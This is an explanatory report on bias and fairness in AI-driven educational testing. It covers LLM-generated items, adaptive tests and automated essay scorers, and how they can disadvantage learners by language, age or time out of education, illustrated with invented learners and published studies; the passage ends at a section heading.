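# Bias and fairness in AI-driven assessment of learners with different knowledge, backgrounds and education histories

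## What AI does in educational tests and what counts as unfair

AI-driven assessment covers any educational test in which software writes the questions, picks the question a learner sees next, marks the answers, or turns the marks into a grade or placement. Such a test is biased when two learners of equal ability get different results because of something else about them, such as their first language, dialect, age, prior knowledge of the topic, or education history (where, how long and how recently they studied). The problem is older than AI, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from people who worked on paper tests.

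In this report, an item is a single question or task together with its scoring rule. An automated scorer is software that scores written or spoken answers. A human reference score is the score that trained raters gave the same answer, and developers use it to check the automated scorer. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text and can write and judge text.

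### One answer, four pieces of software

Amina is an invented learner. She is 34, speaks Arabic as her first language, left school at 16, and has applied for a college course that requires a mathematics test in English. One item reads: "A store marks down an $80 coat by 15 per cent, then knocks another 10 per cent off the reduced price at the register. How much does the shopper save? Explain your working." (The price falls to $68 and then to $61.20, so the answer is $18.80.)

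An LLM may well have drafted that item. These models learn which words tend to follow which (Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues, 2024, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*), so they carry over the habits of their training text and can write items containing terms that under-represented groups do not know. Amina can take a percentage of a number, but she has never met "marks down" or "knocks off". Human reviewers remove some of this material before a test goes live. Lorié and Dadey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, cite two studies of the Duolingo English Test, an online English exam, in which expert reviewers kept 454 of 789 generated reading passages and 725 of 900 listening tasks. Those totals do not show how many of the rejections had to do with fairness.

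In an adaptive test, an algorithm decides whether Amina sees this item. It gives her a harder item after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Bulut and colleagues give two examples of adaptive tests, the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate study, and the NCLEX, a licensing exam for nurses. If the idiom causes Amina to get an early item wrong, the software lowers its estimate of her mathematical ability and sends her easier questions. She can bring the estimate back up by answering those correctly, but a short test may end before she has done so.

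The AI then scores her written explanation. Her sentences are short, and some follow Arabic word order. A scorer trained on other people's answers may have learned to link fluent English with high marks. If it has, it will mark her down for her prose even though the item tests percentages.

Finally, a person or a rule acts on the score. If Amina scores below the college's cut-off, she goes into a remedial class or gets no place. Baker, writing for the OECD in 2023, noted that an algorithm that systematically underrates the English of learners from some countries can deny them college admission. Scores also affect whole schools. Texas rates its districts and campuses from A to F, and 11 of those ratings were due to rise after the state rescored answers on STAAR, its standard school test, according to Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*. The 74's *The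 schools turning to AI to rate students beyond standard grades* (2026) describes schools that use AI to make the judgement itself, evaluating academic and "soft" skills for new kinds of report card. A communication rating, for example, could easily end up partly measuring how fluent a pupil's English is.

### Trained scorers and prompted models

A trained scorer gets its scoring rule from examples. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how Texas builds its scoring engine. Students answer new items in a field test that does not affect their results. Educators agree on model answers for each score point, human raters score the field-test answers, and developers fit the engine to those scores. The agency then tests the engine on answers it has not processed before. To pass, the engine must agree with human raters as often as they agree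 with one another, and its scores must have a similar spread to theirs.

In live use, the engine scores every English-language answer first. Human raters then score at least a quarter of these answers as a check. They also score answers on the border between two scores and answers whose vocabulary does not overlap with that of the training answers. If a human has scored an answer, the human's score stands. Only humans score the Spanish-language tests.

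A teacher or programmer can prompt an LLM to score answers by giving it the scoring guide, perhaps with a few marked examples. This requires no further training of the model.

Some scorers that use LLMs sort answers into score categories instead of generating text. Lorié and Dadey note that Cambium, a testing company, has used LLMs this way since 2020. Developers train these models on human scores, much as they trained the older engines, which counted features of grammar and vocabulary. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that Texas officials stress that their engine differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT because it does not "learn" from one response to the next. That may reassure parents about consistency, but the engine could still have learned something unfair during its original training.

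State tests rely on trained scoring models mainly to save money and time. A spokesperson for the Texas agency told Menchaca that scoring STAAR essays by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. Lorié and Dadey consider public chatbots a poor fit for this work because a state needs to give identical answers identical scores and to control children's data. They also cite 2024 research in which models of the GPT-4 generation scored unevenly from task to task. That finding is now dated, but the concern about data still applies.

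In language testing, generative models already write much of the material. Duolingo assembles both its official and its practice test from banks of generated items that human experts have reviewed in several stages, according to *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment* (2025). Trained engines have scored language tests for longer than generative models have written them, and researchers at Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL exam of academic English, did some of the most careful work on the fairness of these engines.

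AI used in classrooms faces far fewer checks. Many teachers have asked a chatbot for a quiz, and companies sell AI graders directly to teachers. One such grader is CoGrader, which its maker says more than 100,000 teachers use. According to an announcement in EdTech Chronicle, *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point of TEA* (2026), it came within one point of the official score on 98.3 per cent of 1,764 STAAR answers. But Texas marks its long essays out of 5 and its short answers out of 1 or 2, so one point is a large difference. A grader that took a point off every English learner's essay and nobody else's could still reach 100 per cent on that measure.

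### What the test is meant to measure

Whether Amina's lost marks are unfair depends on the construct, the knowledge or skill that the test is meant to measure. In *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, an ETS paper that much later work builds on, Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019) call a test fair when scores differ only because test-takers differ in that knowledge or skill. Score differences from any other source are construct-irrelevant.

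Here is the coat item's arithmetic in plainer words: "A coat costs $80. The price goes down by 15%. Then the new price goes down by 10%. How many dollars cheaper is the coat now?" If Amina solves this version but fails the original, the marks she lost are a construct-irrelevant difference, because the test is supposed to measure percentages. If the college were testing everyday commercial English, it would be fair to ask about "marks down". The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* (2025) gives the example of a mathematics test so heavy in language that it has become a reading test, which disadvantages English learners and pupils with learning disabilities most.

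Education history also needs care, because it can affect both the skill being tested and a learner's ability to show it. If Amina scores low because she has forgotten, after 18 years, that the second discount applies to the reduced price, her score is accurate, regardless of the quality of her schooling. But the score is wrong if she loses marks because she has never typed a calculation on a screen. Loukina and colleagues mention screen resolution as a similar irrelevant factor. An auditor who sees only that older learners score lower cannot tell these cases apart.

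### Three meanings of fairness

People who call a test fair can mean at least three different things, so they often misunderstand one another. The first is equal average scores across groups. The second is equal scores at equal ability, where learners who know the same amount get the same score on average, whatever group they belong to. Analysts apply this second idea to single items when they look for differential item functioning (DIF). The third is equal accuracy, where the scorer makes errors of the same size and frequency in every group.

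A small example illustrates the problem. Two groups of 20 learners take a test scored out of 10, and each learner's true level is either 8 or 4. Group A has 14 learners at level 8 and 6 at level 4. Group B, which had worse schooling, has 4 at level 8 and 16 at level 4. The table gives the results of three scorers, where accuracy is the share of learners whose score equals their true level.

| Scorer | Mean, A | Mean, B | Equal scores at equal ability? | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B |
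|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 6.8 | 4.8 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Makes no errors, then adds 2 points for everyone in B | 6.8 | 6.8 | No | 100% | 0% |
| Gives half of all weaker learners 2 points too many | 7.1 | 5.6 | Yes, on average | 85% | 60% |

With the errorless scorer, the two groups' average scores differ by 2 points. Adding 2 points to every score in group B closes the gap but makes every score in B 2 points too high. A level-8 learner in B then gets 10, while an equally able learner in A gets 8.

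The lenient scorer is the more realistic case. It has no information about groups and scores weaker learners the same way in both, yet it is wrong about 3 learners in A and 8 in B because B has more learners at the level where it errs. A developer could correct five of the errors in B and none in A. Accuracy would then be 85 per cent in both groups, but weaker learners would score 5.0 on average in A and about 4.4 in B. Developing a scorer that makes fewer errors on everybody would avoid this, but it takes longer and costs more.

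*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) found that automated scorers do well on answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong, but their errors are concentrated among partly correct ones. A group that gives many partly correct answers, such as people returning to a subject after years away, would therefore get less reliable scores, even if the scorer had no information about who they are.

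Loukina and colleagues found this conflict between fairness measures in data from an English speaking test taken by 4,452 people with six first languages. They did not require groups to have equal average scores, because unequal access to education makes some differences in performance likely. Instead, they checked whether the machine was equally accurate for every group, whether a group's machine scores were higher or lower overall than its human scores, and whether people of equal ability got equal scores. When they built a separate scorer for each first language, the overall differences between machine and human scores disappeared. But among speakers with the same human score, first language explained 13.5 per cent of the variation in scoring error, up from 6.2 per cent with a single scorer for everyone. They concluded that a scorer can meet all three criteria if it reproduces human scores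 perfectly or if every group has the same spread of scores, and that otherwise a developer may have to choose between them.

For a test used to compare people across groups, such as an admissions exam, the most important fairness criterion seems to be that equally able people get equal scores. Applicants compete with each other, and it is hard to defend scoring two equally able applicants differently. Equal accuracy across groups still matters, because a group with noisier scores receives more wrong decisions.

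A gap in averages is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own, though a large gap is a good reason to investigate. The errorless scorer produced a gap without bias, and the 2-point bonus produced equal averages despite a lot of bias. In the speaking data, human raters gave German speakers an average of 3.35 out of 4 and Japanese speakers 2.29. Better English teaching in Germany could explain that gap, but so could raters who struggle with Japanese accents.

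### Why human scores are the yardstick, and what is wrong with them

Checking whether learners of equal ability get equal scores requires a measure of ability, which nobody can observe directly. Trained raters with a scoring guide are the nearest available substitute, because they can read for meaning and a testing agency can check their work. Automated scoring, as Lorié and Dadey define it, therefore aims to replicate the scores that expert humans would give. Recent LLM work still uses human scores as the standard. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) defines "bias" as the average difference between the model's score and a human consensus score.

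Such a measure cannot detect a bias that the human raters share. Suppose an essay deserves a 4, but raters habitually give 3 to writers of a certain dialect. A machine trained on those raters' scores also gives 3, so the audit shows no bias. A better machine that gives 4 would appear too generous to that group by a full point.

It is hard to say how often this happens. In the speaking data, about 6 per cent of answers had two human scores, and the two correlated at only 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is evidence of noise but not of bias, since raters who disagree at random harm no group in particular. Loukina and colleagues accepted that bias might remain in the human scores and pass into the model, but they treated the scores as correct for simplicity.

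Human scorers also make mistakes. Menchaca reports that reviewers in Texas raised more than 13,300 STAAR reading scores in 2026, and that humans had given 42 per cent of the original scores. These figures don't show whether people or the engine score more accurately, because schools choose which answers to send back and humans are given the borderline cases.

Unreliable human scores also make fairness results less reliable. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of automated scorers for a French exam, found no overall bias by language, gender or task. But it found small biases by language and task among essays on which the human raters agreed weakly.

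In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) gives the clearest example of how similar agreement with human raters can hide scoring differences between language groups. Gayed trained an open LLM on 480 essays and used it to score 12,100 others from TOEFL. Human raters had put 61.2 per cent of German speakers' essays in the high band, but only 17.1 per cent of Japanese speakers'. The LLM agreed with the human band about equally often for every first language, between 75.6 and 79.8 per cent of the time. But among essays in the same human band, it gave writers from European-language backgrounds 0.21 to 0.33 points more, on a five-point scale, than writers from East Asian ones.

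That could be bias in the machine or a real difference in skill, since the medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5 and the European-language writers may be nearer the top of it. Gayed could not tell which, because the public data contain only the bands and not the raters' original half-point scores. Those scores would help, though they would still be the same raters' judgements.

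## Deciding what to measure and designing for the learners who will take the test

The people responsible for a test have to decide what its scores are for before anyone writes or generates a question. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a score gap between two groups is construct-irrelevant, meaning that it comes from something the test isn't meant to measure. This decision also determines what help learners may have and which tasks the developer can hand over to software.

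### Listing what an item demands

The developer begins by writing a claim that states what a learner with a passing score can do and what someone will use the score to decide. "Good at mathematics" is too vague. A college that places new students in courses might write, "A learner who passes can turn an everyday situation into a linear equation and solve it, and so can start college algebra without a remedial class."

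The developer then takes a draft item and lists everything a learner needs for full marks, including things so ordinary that the item's author never noticed them. For example, an item might read, "Gym A charges a $45 joining fee and monthly dues of $30. Gym B waives the joining fee but charges $35 a month. In which month does Gym A become the cheaper deal overall? Type your working in the box. You have two minutes." (After nine months both gyms have cost $315, so the answer is the tenth.) *Some context on context* (Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn, 2020) includes health club fees among its examples of situations that word problems take for granted but some readers have never met.

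Three invented learners sit the test. Jack is 18 and finished school in June. Denise is 33 and has been out of education for fifteen years. Linh is 24, did well in mathematics at school in Vietnam, and arrived last year.

| Demand | Part of the construct? | Jack | Denise | Linh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the equation and solving it | Yes | Practised it this spring | Last did it at 18 | Strong |
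| Knowing "waives" and "dues" | No | Knows both | Knows both | Knows neither |
| Reading five sentences of English | Partly, since the course is in English | Easy | Easy | Slow but manages |
| Finishing in two minutes | No, the course has no such limit | Used to it | Rushes and slips | Spends half of it reading |
| Typing algebra into a text box | No | Did it at school | Has never done it | Has only done it by hand |
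| Knowing that a bare answer loses marks | No | Teachers told him | Has forgotten | Her school had other rules |

A developer who fills in the last three columns from imagination will get some of them wrong, so it helps to watch a few learners of each kind work through the item aloud. The developer should then remove every demand marked "no", or at least record the reason for keeping any that would cost too much to remove.

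Reasonable people disagree about how much English an algebra placement should take into account. A college that teaches algebra in English can argue that Linh needs enough English to follow the textbook. But a textbook explains its terms, and nobody needs to know the word "waives" to pass algebra. A separate English score would serve the college better, because the college couldn't tell from one mixed score whether Linh needs language support or more algebra.

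Suppose that Jack could solve 54 per cent of problems like this, Denise 60 per cent and Linh 90 per cent if the time limit, typing and wording did not hinder them. The time limit and typing make Denise miss one in ten of the problems she could have solved, and the wording makes Linh miss four in ten of hers, so all three score 54 per cent. With a pass mark of 60 per cent, they all go into the remedial class, although only Jack needs it. Plainer wording would raise Linh's score to 90 per cent, and more time with handwritten working would raise Denise's to 60 per cent, just enough to pass.

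None of this is unique to AI, but automation makes mistakes more harmful. If the instructions for an item generator accidentally include an unneeded demand, it can appear in thousands of items.

### Topic knowledge in reading tests

Every reading passage is about something, so a reading test always measures some topic knowledge too. Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, tried to find out how much. They gave 624 pupils at a Wisconsin middle school a quiz on baseball, which teachers read aloud so that poor reading would not lower anyone's score. They then chose 64 of them, 16 for each combination of good or poor reading and high or low knowledge of the game. Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning and then retold it. The table gives the average number of ideas they recalled, out of 197.

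| | High baseball knowledge | Low baseball knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers | 131.5 | 68.4 |
| Poor readers | 113.8 | 48.4 |

Poor readers who knew baseball recalled far more than good readers who did not. On average, readers who knew baseball recalled about 64 more ideas than those who did not, and good readers recalled about 19 more than poor readers. Recht and Leslie found no significant effect of reading ability when they tested all eight measures together, and people have often cited the study as proof that knowledge matters more than reading skill.

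Seidenberg and Farry-Thorn reject that interpretation of the study. It left out pupils with the weakest vocabularies, which narrowed the gap between good and poor readers, and 16 pupils per group is too few to detect a modest difference. They are right that failing to find an effect does not show there is none, but they go too far in concluding that the good and poor readers performed alike. When the retelling scores are tested alone, using the published averages and error variance, the 19-idea difference is significant (F = 7.2, p just under 0.01). Choosing one measure of eight makes this a lenient test, but reading ability probably did make some difference.

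A test designer doesn't need to settle that debate. Fairness depends on whether two people who read equally well get different scores because one knows the topic, and nobody in the debate disputes that this happens. The size of the effect in an ordinary test is less clear, because Recht and Leslie compared readers at the top and bottom of the knowledge range, and retelling a ball game is not much like answering comprehension questions.

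Their sample also shows how the choice of topic can create a difference between groups. The high-knowledge group had 22 boys and 10 girls, and the low-knowledge group had 10 boys and 22 girls, so a reading test built on that passage would probably have favoured boys.

A larger study found that comprehension does not rise steadily with knowledge. O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini (2019), in *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?*, tested 3,534 American high-school students on their knowledge of ecology and then on their comprehension of texts about it. They found a threshold at about 59 per cent correct on the knowledge test. Below it, comprehension hardly rose with knowledge (a slope of 0.18), and above it, comprehension rose steeply (0.81). In one quick part of the knowledge test, students saw 44 words and decided which had to do with ecosystems, according to the Association for Psychological Science's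 *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*. The study covers one topic and did not manipulate students' knowledge, so the 59 per cent threshold can't be assumed to hold for other tests. However, a developer can add a similar word check to a trial to see whether low scorers lacked reading skill or knowledge of the topic.

Whether a test should reward topic knowledge depends on what its scores are meant to show. A nursing course may fairly expect applicants to understand a passage on infection. A general reading test should spread its passages over many topics, which reduces random error but not a disadvantage that every passage shares. Suppose familiarity shifts a learner's score on any one passage by about 10 points, up or down at random. The error is 10 points on a test with one passage and about 3.3 points on a test with nine (10 divided by the square root of 9).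 But if Linh is unfamiliar with all nine topics because the passages all assume an American childhood, she loses 10 points on each, and her average is still 10 points too low. Short adaptive tests are vulnerable to both kinds of error because they have room for few passages.

These studies used conventional passages and human scoring, so they do not show whether passages written by an LLM depend more or less on local knowledge than passages written by people.

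How recently learners studied a topic can also affect their scores. Learning & the Brain's *The Complex Relationship between Knowledge and Reading* describes a 2026 quasi-experiment by Smith and colleagues with eight-year-olds at a fairly affluent Australian school. Pupils studied a topic in class, then read a related passage either soon afterwards or four weeks later. The delay lowered the scores of weaker readers but had no significant effect on stronger ones. This suggests that Denise's gap of fifteen years could matter a good deal.

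### Adults who return to study

How much a returning adult appears to have forgotten depends on the question format. *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, a 2015 American Educator column by the psychologist Daniel Willingham, reviews studies in which students sat a second exam some time after a course. Their scores had fallen by about 28 per cent on questions that required them to recall an answer (22 experiments) and by about 16 per cent on questions that only required them to recognise it (52 experiments). A developer who swaps multiple choice for typed answers, because an AI can now score them, will probably widen the gap between Jack and Denise even though neither has changed. That may be the right choice if the course requires recall, but the developer should make it deliberately.

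Most forgetting happens in the first few years. Conway and colleagues used two-option questions to test people who had taken a college psychology course three months to ten years earlier. Accuracy was 80 per cent after three months and 65 per cent after three years, then barely changed. Since guessing earns 50 per cent, those scores correspond to knowing roughly 60 per cent and 30 per cent of the material. The study didn't cover a gap as long as Denise's fifteen years, but if the curve stays flat, she remembers about as much as someone who left school three or four years ago.

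However, the number of years since someone last studied a subject is only a crude guide to how much that person remembers. Willingham describes seniors at MIT who retook a first-year mechanics exam. Biology majors had lost about 55 per cent of their ability to solve the problems, while physics majors had lost none. The psychologist Harry Bahrick tested 1,726 people on school algebra and geometry, some of whom had taken their last course many decades earlier. People who had studied beyond calculus had kept their algebra for 50 years, even if they never used it. Bahrick told West (1991), in *Psychologist Examines Retention of Mathematical Knowledge*, that the rate of forgetting seemed to depend on conditions such as the length of time over which people had spread their study, rather than on ability.

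People also relearn faster than they learn. In another study that Willingham reports, former missionaries to Japan and Korea relearned words they had forgotten much more quickly than they learned invented ones. This matters for the college's claim, because a student who cannot solve a problem today does not necessarily need a term of remedial algebra. Jack may well need one, but a fortnight's revision and a second attempt could be enough for Denise. If the college interprets her first score as it does Jack's, she may spend a term on a course she doesn't need. Adaptive software has the same problem when it estimates what a returning learner has mastered.

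MDRC, a research organisation that evaluates social programmes, notes that standardised placement tests often put students into remedial courses when they could have passed college-level ones. High-school grades are generally better predictors, but Perkins, Carrier and Schaffer, in *Non-Traditional Status and Community College Placement*, found that they predicted grades in college mathematics and English less well as more years passed since high school. The study covered over 9,000 students at one rural Wyoming college. They suggest guided self-placement, in which students see what each course requires and choose for themselves. Their published abstract, *Course Placement for Non-Traditional Community College Students* (2024), concludes that placement decisions should take the years since graduation into account.

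Some colleges already take account of how long ago a learner finished school or took a test. Under the *Admission Requirements* of Blue Ridge Community College in Virginia, people who finished high school six or more years ago may place themselves in courses, and SAT, ACT and GED scores expire after five years. California's colleges moved towards placing students by their school record, and California Competes (2023) found that adults aged 25 and over who enrolled in college-level English were about as likely as younger students to complete it within a year. Those who enrolled in college-level mathematics were nearly as likely to complete it. Many adults never enrolled in either subject, though, so those who did may have been better prepared than the rest.

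A returning adult may find the test unfamiliar. In PBS's *Would I Pass the Test*, a reporter takes the Accuplacer, a computer-based placement test, more than 20 years after her last exam. She notes that many people first hear of it when a college tells them to walk down the hall and take it. This is anecdotal, but a college can check it by asking its own applicants. There is little direct evidence on how much of a returning adult's low score on an AI-driven test comes from the time limit, the keyboard or the format.

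### Age is a poor stand-in for time away

Comparisons between age groups can mislead. If 50-year-olds score lower than 30-year-olds today, they may have lost skills with age, or their generation may have had less schooling. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations using German data from adults who took literacy and numeracy tests twice, 3.5 years apart. Average skills rose into people's forties, then fell slightly in literacy and more steeply in numeracy. Skills declined at older ages only among people who used them less than average. A developer therefore has no good reason to expect a 40-year-old to do worse than a 25-year-old merely because of age.

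Duolingo publishes scores by age for its English test. The table shows average scores for three of the five age groups (Michalowski, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025, *Duolingo English Test*). The standard deviation of overall scores is about 21 points.

| Age | Reading | Writing | Listening | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | 106.9 | 110.3 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| 26–30 | 112.9 | 113.3 | 111.6 | 113.4 |
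| 41 and over | 108.3 | 104.7 | 102.7 | 106.2 |

The over-40s score slightly higher than the teenagers in reading and about 6 points lower in writing and listening. An overall gap in ability would not produce that pattern. It could reflect a real difference in skills, for instance if older people learned their English mainly from books, or it could come from the tasks. *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues, 2024) describes a reading task in which people choose options or highlight text. In one of the writing tasks, they have 30 seconds to prepare and five minutes to type. Someone who types 20 words a minute can produce at most 100 words in that time, and someone who types 40 can produce 200. Poorer hearing or cheap headphones could lower listening scores.

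Michalowski and colleagues warn that their test takers are not a representative sample and that group averages are not an analysis of bias. Their data also cannot separate these explanations, because the test does not record how long people have been out of education. A simple trial could separate some of them by measuring typing speed and giving a random half of the participants ten minutes instead of five.

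### What each design choice gains and costs

Most research on changed test conditions concerns accommodations, changes made for particular learners, such as a glossary for English learners. A good study gives both versions of the test to learners who need the change and to learners who do not. If a glossary raises English learners' scores from 50 to 58 and everyone else's from 70 to 71, it has removed an obstacle that only English learners faced. If everyone else's scores also rise by 8 points, the glossary has made the test easier for all, and the developer should offer it to everybody or to nobody.

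Plainer wording is the easiest change to make, and it helps Linh without singling her out. The University of Minnesota's National Center on Educational Outcomes (NCEO) reviewed recent studies of English learners and found the strongest evidence for simplified English and for Spanish translations. But an editor who simplifies the wording can accidentally remove part of the construct. For example, "at least" and "at most" are mathematical terms, and a learner who cannot tell them apart has a problem with mathematics. Smith, Snow and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Background Knowledge in Reading Comprehension*, also found that readers who know little about a topic do better with highly cohesive text, so cutting every "because" and "therefore" may make a passage harder for them.

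A glossary is useful when an item's wording must stay the same for everyone, but studies have found only small or inconsistent benefits. A 2009 meta-analysis of seven accommodations for English learners, summarised by the US Institute of Education Sciences, found that only dictionaries and glossaries raised scores by a statistically significant amount, and the effect was small. *On the Effectiveness of Pop-Up English Language Glossary Accommodations for EL Students* reports a randomised trial in state tests, in which pop-up glossaries with audio gave English learners inconsistent benefits, with signs of a slight negative effect in grade 3. One plausible reason is that looking up words takes time and attention that young children can't easily spare. Developers should allow more time when they provide a glossary and check that it doesn't define the term the item tests.

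A Vietnamese version of the gym problem might help Linh more than any glossary. But translation works only for people who learned the subject in that language, and NCEO supports it only for pupils who know enough Spanish. A child who speaks Spanish at home but has studied fractions only in English may do worse on the Spanish paper. Learners should therefore be able to choose a version and, preferably, switch between versions during the test. This takes considerable work, because developers must check that each translation is no easier or harder than the original and provide a scorer for each language, with evidence specific to that language. Language tests can offer translated instructions but not translated tasks.

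Extra time suits any test that isn't meant to measure speed. The simplest policy is to give everyone a generous limit, so that Denise doesn't have to prove she needs it. The drawbacks are longer sessions, tired learners and more opportunity to cheat at home. Speed is sometimes part of the construct, because a student has to follow a lecture at the lecturer's pace. A developer who is unsure can run the same kind of trial as for a glossary, giving a random half of the learners double time. If scores hardly differ between the two halves, the original limit was harmless.

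Practice tests make an unfamiliar format familiar, and automation has made them much cheaper. Burstein and colleagues explain that Duolingo can offer a free practice test because software generates the items and instantly estimates the score. This helps people like Denise, who may not have sat a test since school, but only if they know the practice test exists and have the time and a device to use it. People with more time and easier access to a device can rehearse until they have learned the format's tricks. A short compulsory warm-up inside the test gives everyone some practice with the format.

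Letting learners respond in several ways can reveal knowledge that a single format would miss. Recht and Leslie cite an earlier experiment in which reading-disabled children recalled less of a story in words than other children did, but showed equal understanding when they acted it out. Denise could photograph her handwritten algebra, and Linh could explain hers aloud. But each added format needs evidence that its scores mean the same thing as scores from the other formats. Automated scorers may be less accurate with handwriting or accented speech than with typed text, in which case adding a format would replace one construct-irrelevant difference with another.

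The newest option is to tailor the context. An LLM can turn the gym problem into one about phone plans, bus passes or fishing licences in seconds, and the evidence on baseball suggests that a familiar setting would help. The objections are stronger than for the other choices. Each learner may get a slightly different item, so nobody knows how hard each version is until enough people have answered it. Software that picks a setting from a learner's name or first language will stereotype some learners. In a reading test, a familiar topic can let people answer from memory without reading, and Smith and colleagues add that readers' misconceptions about a text affect what they take from it. Tailoring seems reasonable for practice exercises, where little depends on the result. For a test that decides admission, it is safer to let learners choose from a small set of settings that the developer has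 tried out on all groups.

### Whether changed conditions make scores less comparable

Some people object to all such changes on principle. They argue that a standardised test compares learners because everyone does the same task under the same conditions, so a score earned with a glossary and double time is a different kind of score. They are right about some changes. If a test is meant to measure reading and software reads the passage aloud, the score is no longer a valid measure of reading.

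But identical conditions can place different demands on different learners. Linh spends half of the two-minute limit working out "waives", which leaves her less time than Jack for the rest of the question. The meaning of the score has to stay constant, and changing the conditions can preserve that meaning or even improve it. Large testing programmes already work on this basis. *Rethinking “Standardization” in Testing* (2025) lists standard accommodations for English learners and for students with disabilities in NAEP, the national assessment designed to compare American pupils. In *Are Accommodations for English Learners on State Accountability Assessments Evidence-Based?*, Rios, Ihlenfeldt and Chavez (2020) found that every state programme they examined had at least one accommodation for English learners in both reading and mathematics.

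The evidence supports this policy but is not strong. The 2009 meta-analysis found that none of the seven accommodations threatened the validity of conclusions drawn from the scores, but six of them had no significant effect on scores and so were unlikely to distort them. Accommodations with larger effects raise more concern about comparability, so the developer has to test each one. Under the five conditions in WestEd's *Accommodations for English Language Learners and Students with Disabilities* (2019), an accommodation should make the test more accessible, leave the construct unchanged, take account of the learner's background, suit the people who receive it, and be practical to provide.

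Most of these studies concern school pupils taking conventional tests. They provide little evidence about a 33-year-old taking an adaptive test with an automated scorer, where changing the test conditions can have side effects. For example, learners write longer essays when they have extra time, and a scorer trained only on essays written in five minutes may score these inaccurately. Developers should therefore train and check a scorer on answers written under every permitted condition.

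### How automation can narrow the construct

A test can measure too little as well as too much. Automation makes this more likely, because developers favour tasks that software can generate by the thousand and score reliably. They therefore tend to choose short, self-contained texts with definite answers over tasks such as reading two long articles, listening to a lecture and writing an argument that draws on all three.

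In *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, Cushing (2025) compares the Duolingo English Test unfavorably with TOEFL. Cushing finds that both tests give evidence of general English proficiency, but that TOEFL's material and tasks are more academic, with longer reading and listening passages and with speaking and writing tasks that combine information from several texts. Cushing argues that relying on automated item generation and scoring limits how fully a test like Duolingo's can represent academic English. ETS, which runs TOEFL and competes with Duolingo for test takers, published the report. Cushing worked from public documents and sample questions, so the comparison covers the tests' content and offers no evidence on which one better predicts success at university.

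Duolingo's own account lends the argument some support, however. Burstein and colleagues describe a sensible process in which language experts define the construct before they design tasks. Their definition of academic reading includes combining information from several texts or from different parts of a long one. On the items that represent this part of the definition, people complete a text, pick its main idea and choose a title, but they can do all three with a single short passage. The chapter covers only two of the 14 task types the test had at the time, so other tasks may fill some of the gap.

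Narrowing what a test measures can make it less fair in some ways and fairer in others. A student whose schooling gave her years of practice with long academic texts cannot show that skill on a test of short ones, and another student may pass and then struggle in the first seminar. But a test made of many short passages depends less on any single topic, as explained above, and a cheap automated test is available to people who cannot afford the alternative. A university could reasonably accept the narrower test and add a longer writing task of its own.

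Test developers and buyers can check for narrowing with a table that lists each part of the construct definition beside the item types that cover it. If no item type covers a part, the developer must either add a task that does, perhaps with a human scorer, or stop claiming that the test measures that part.

### Which background data to collect

A developer can check for unfair differences only between groups that can be identified in the data. The Duolingo test requires a date of birth and a reason for taking the test, and it asks for gender and first language, which became optional in May 2025. It also records the country that issued the test taker's ID. Michalowski and colleagues acknowledge that they lack data on socioeconomic status. An auditor can use these data to compare people over 40 with people under 20, but not to distinguish a 41-year-old who finished a master's degree last year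 from one who left school at 16.

For learners like Denise and Linh, the useful additions are the year they last studied full time, the highest level they reached, the main language of their schooling, and when they last studied the subject. Asking how often they type on a keyboard would help explain gaps in written tasks. Year of birth is enough for age. The developer also has to record which accommodations each person used.

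The wording of these questions needs its own trial. Nearly 7 per cent of Duolingo sessions came from people who gave English as their first language, and Michalowski and colleagues suspect that some of them misunderstood the question and named their first foreign language. "Which language did you speak at home before you started school?" is harder to misread, though some people will need to give two answers.

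Average scores for small groups are imprecise, even when the data are good. Duolingo reports averages for groups of 30 sessions or more. With a standard deviation of about 21 points, the average of 30 scores has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, which is larger than the gap between the average scores of the over-40s and the 26-to-30s. To measure a small group more precisely, a developer has to recruit more of its members for trials or combine several years of results.

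Collecting more detail about learners also makes them easier to identify. Suppose a college with 1,000 applicants records five age bands, six first languages, four bands of time since education and three regions of schooling. That makes 360 combinations, with fewer than three applicants in each on average, so a file without names could still identify many of them. A recent migrant may also fear that their answers will reach the immigration authorities or affect their score. To reduce these risks, a developer can ask the questions after the test, offer bands instead of exact years, store the answers apart from names, and keep them out of the software that selects and scores items. The law also limits the grounds on which anyone may hold such sensitive data.

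Making background questions optional protects test takers but weakens a bias audit. Duolingo test takers who did not state a first language averaged 102.8 overall, about 8 points below the average for all sessions. The question had been optional for only two months of the year the report covers, so the time of year may explain part of that difference. Still, the people who decline to answer may be the ones it is most important to identify in an audit, so developers should report their number and average score alongside those of every other group.

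## Generating questions and screening them before use

An LLM can draft hundreds of items in an afternoon, so most of the developer's work is deciding which ones to discard. Unfairness can enter at every step, and later checks do not catch all of it.

### How an LLM produces an item

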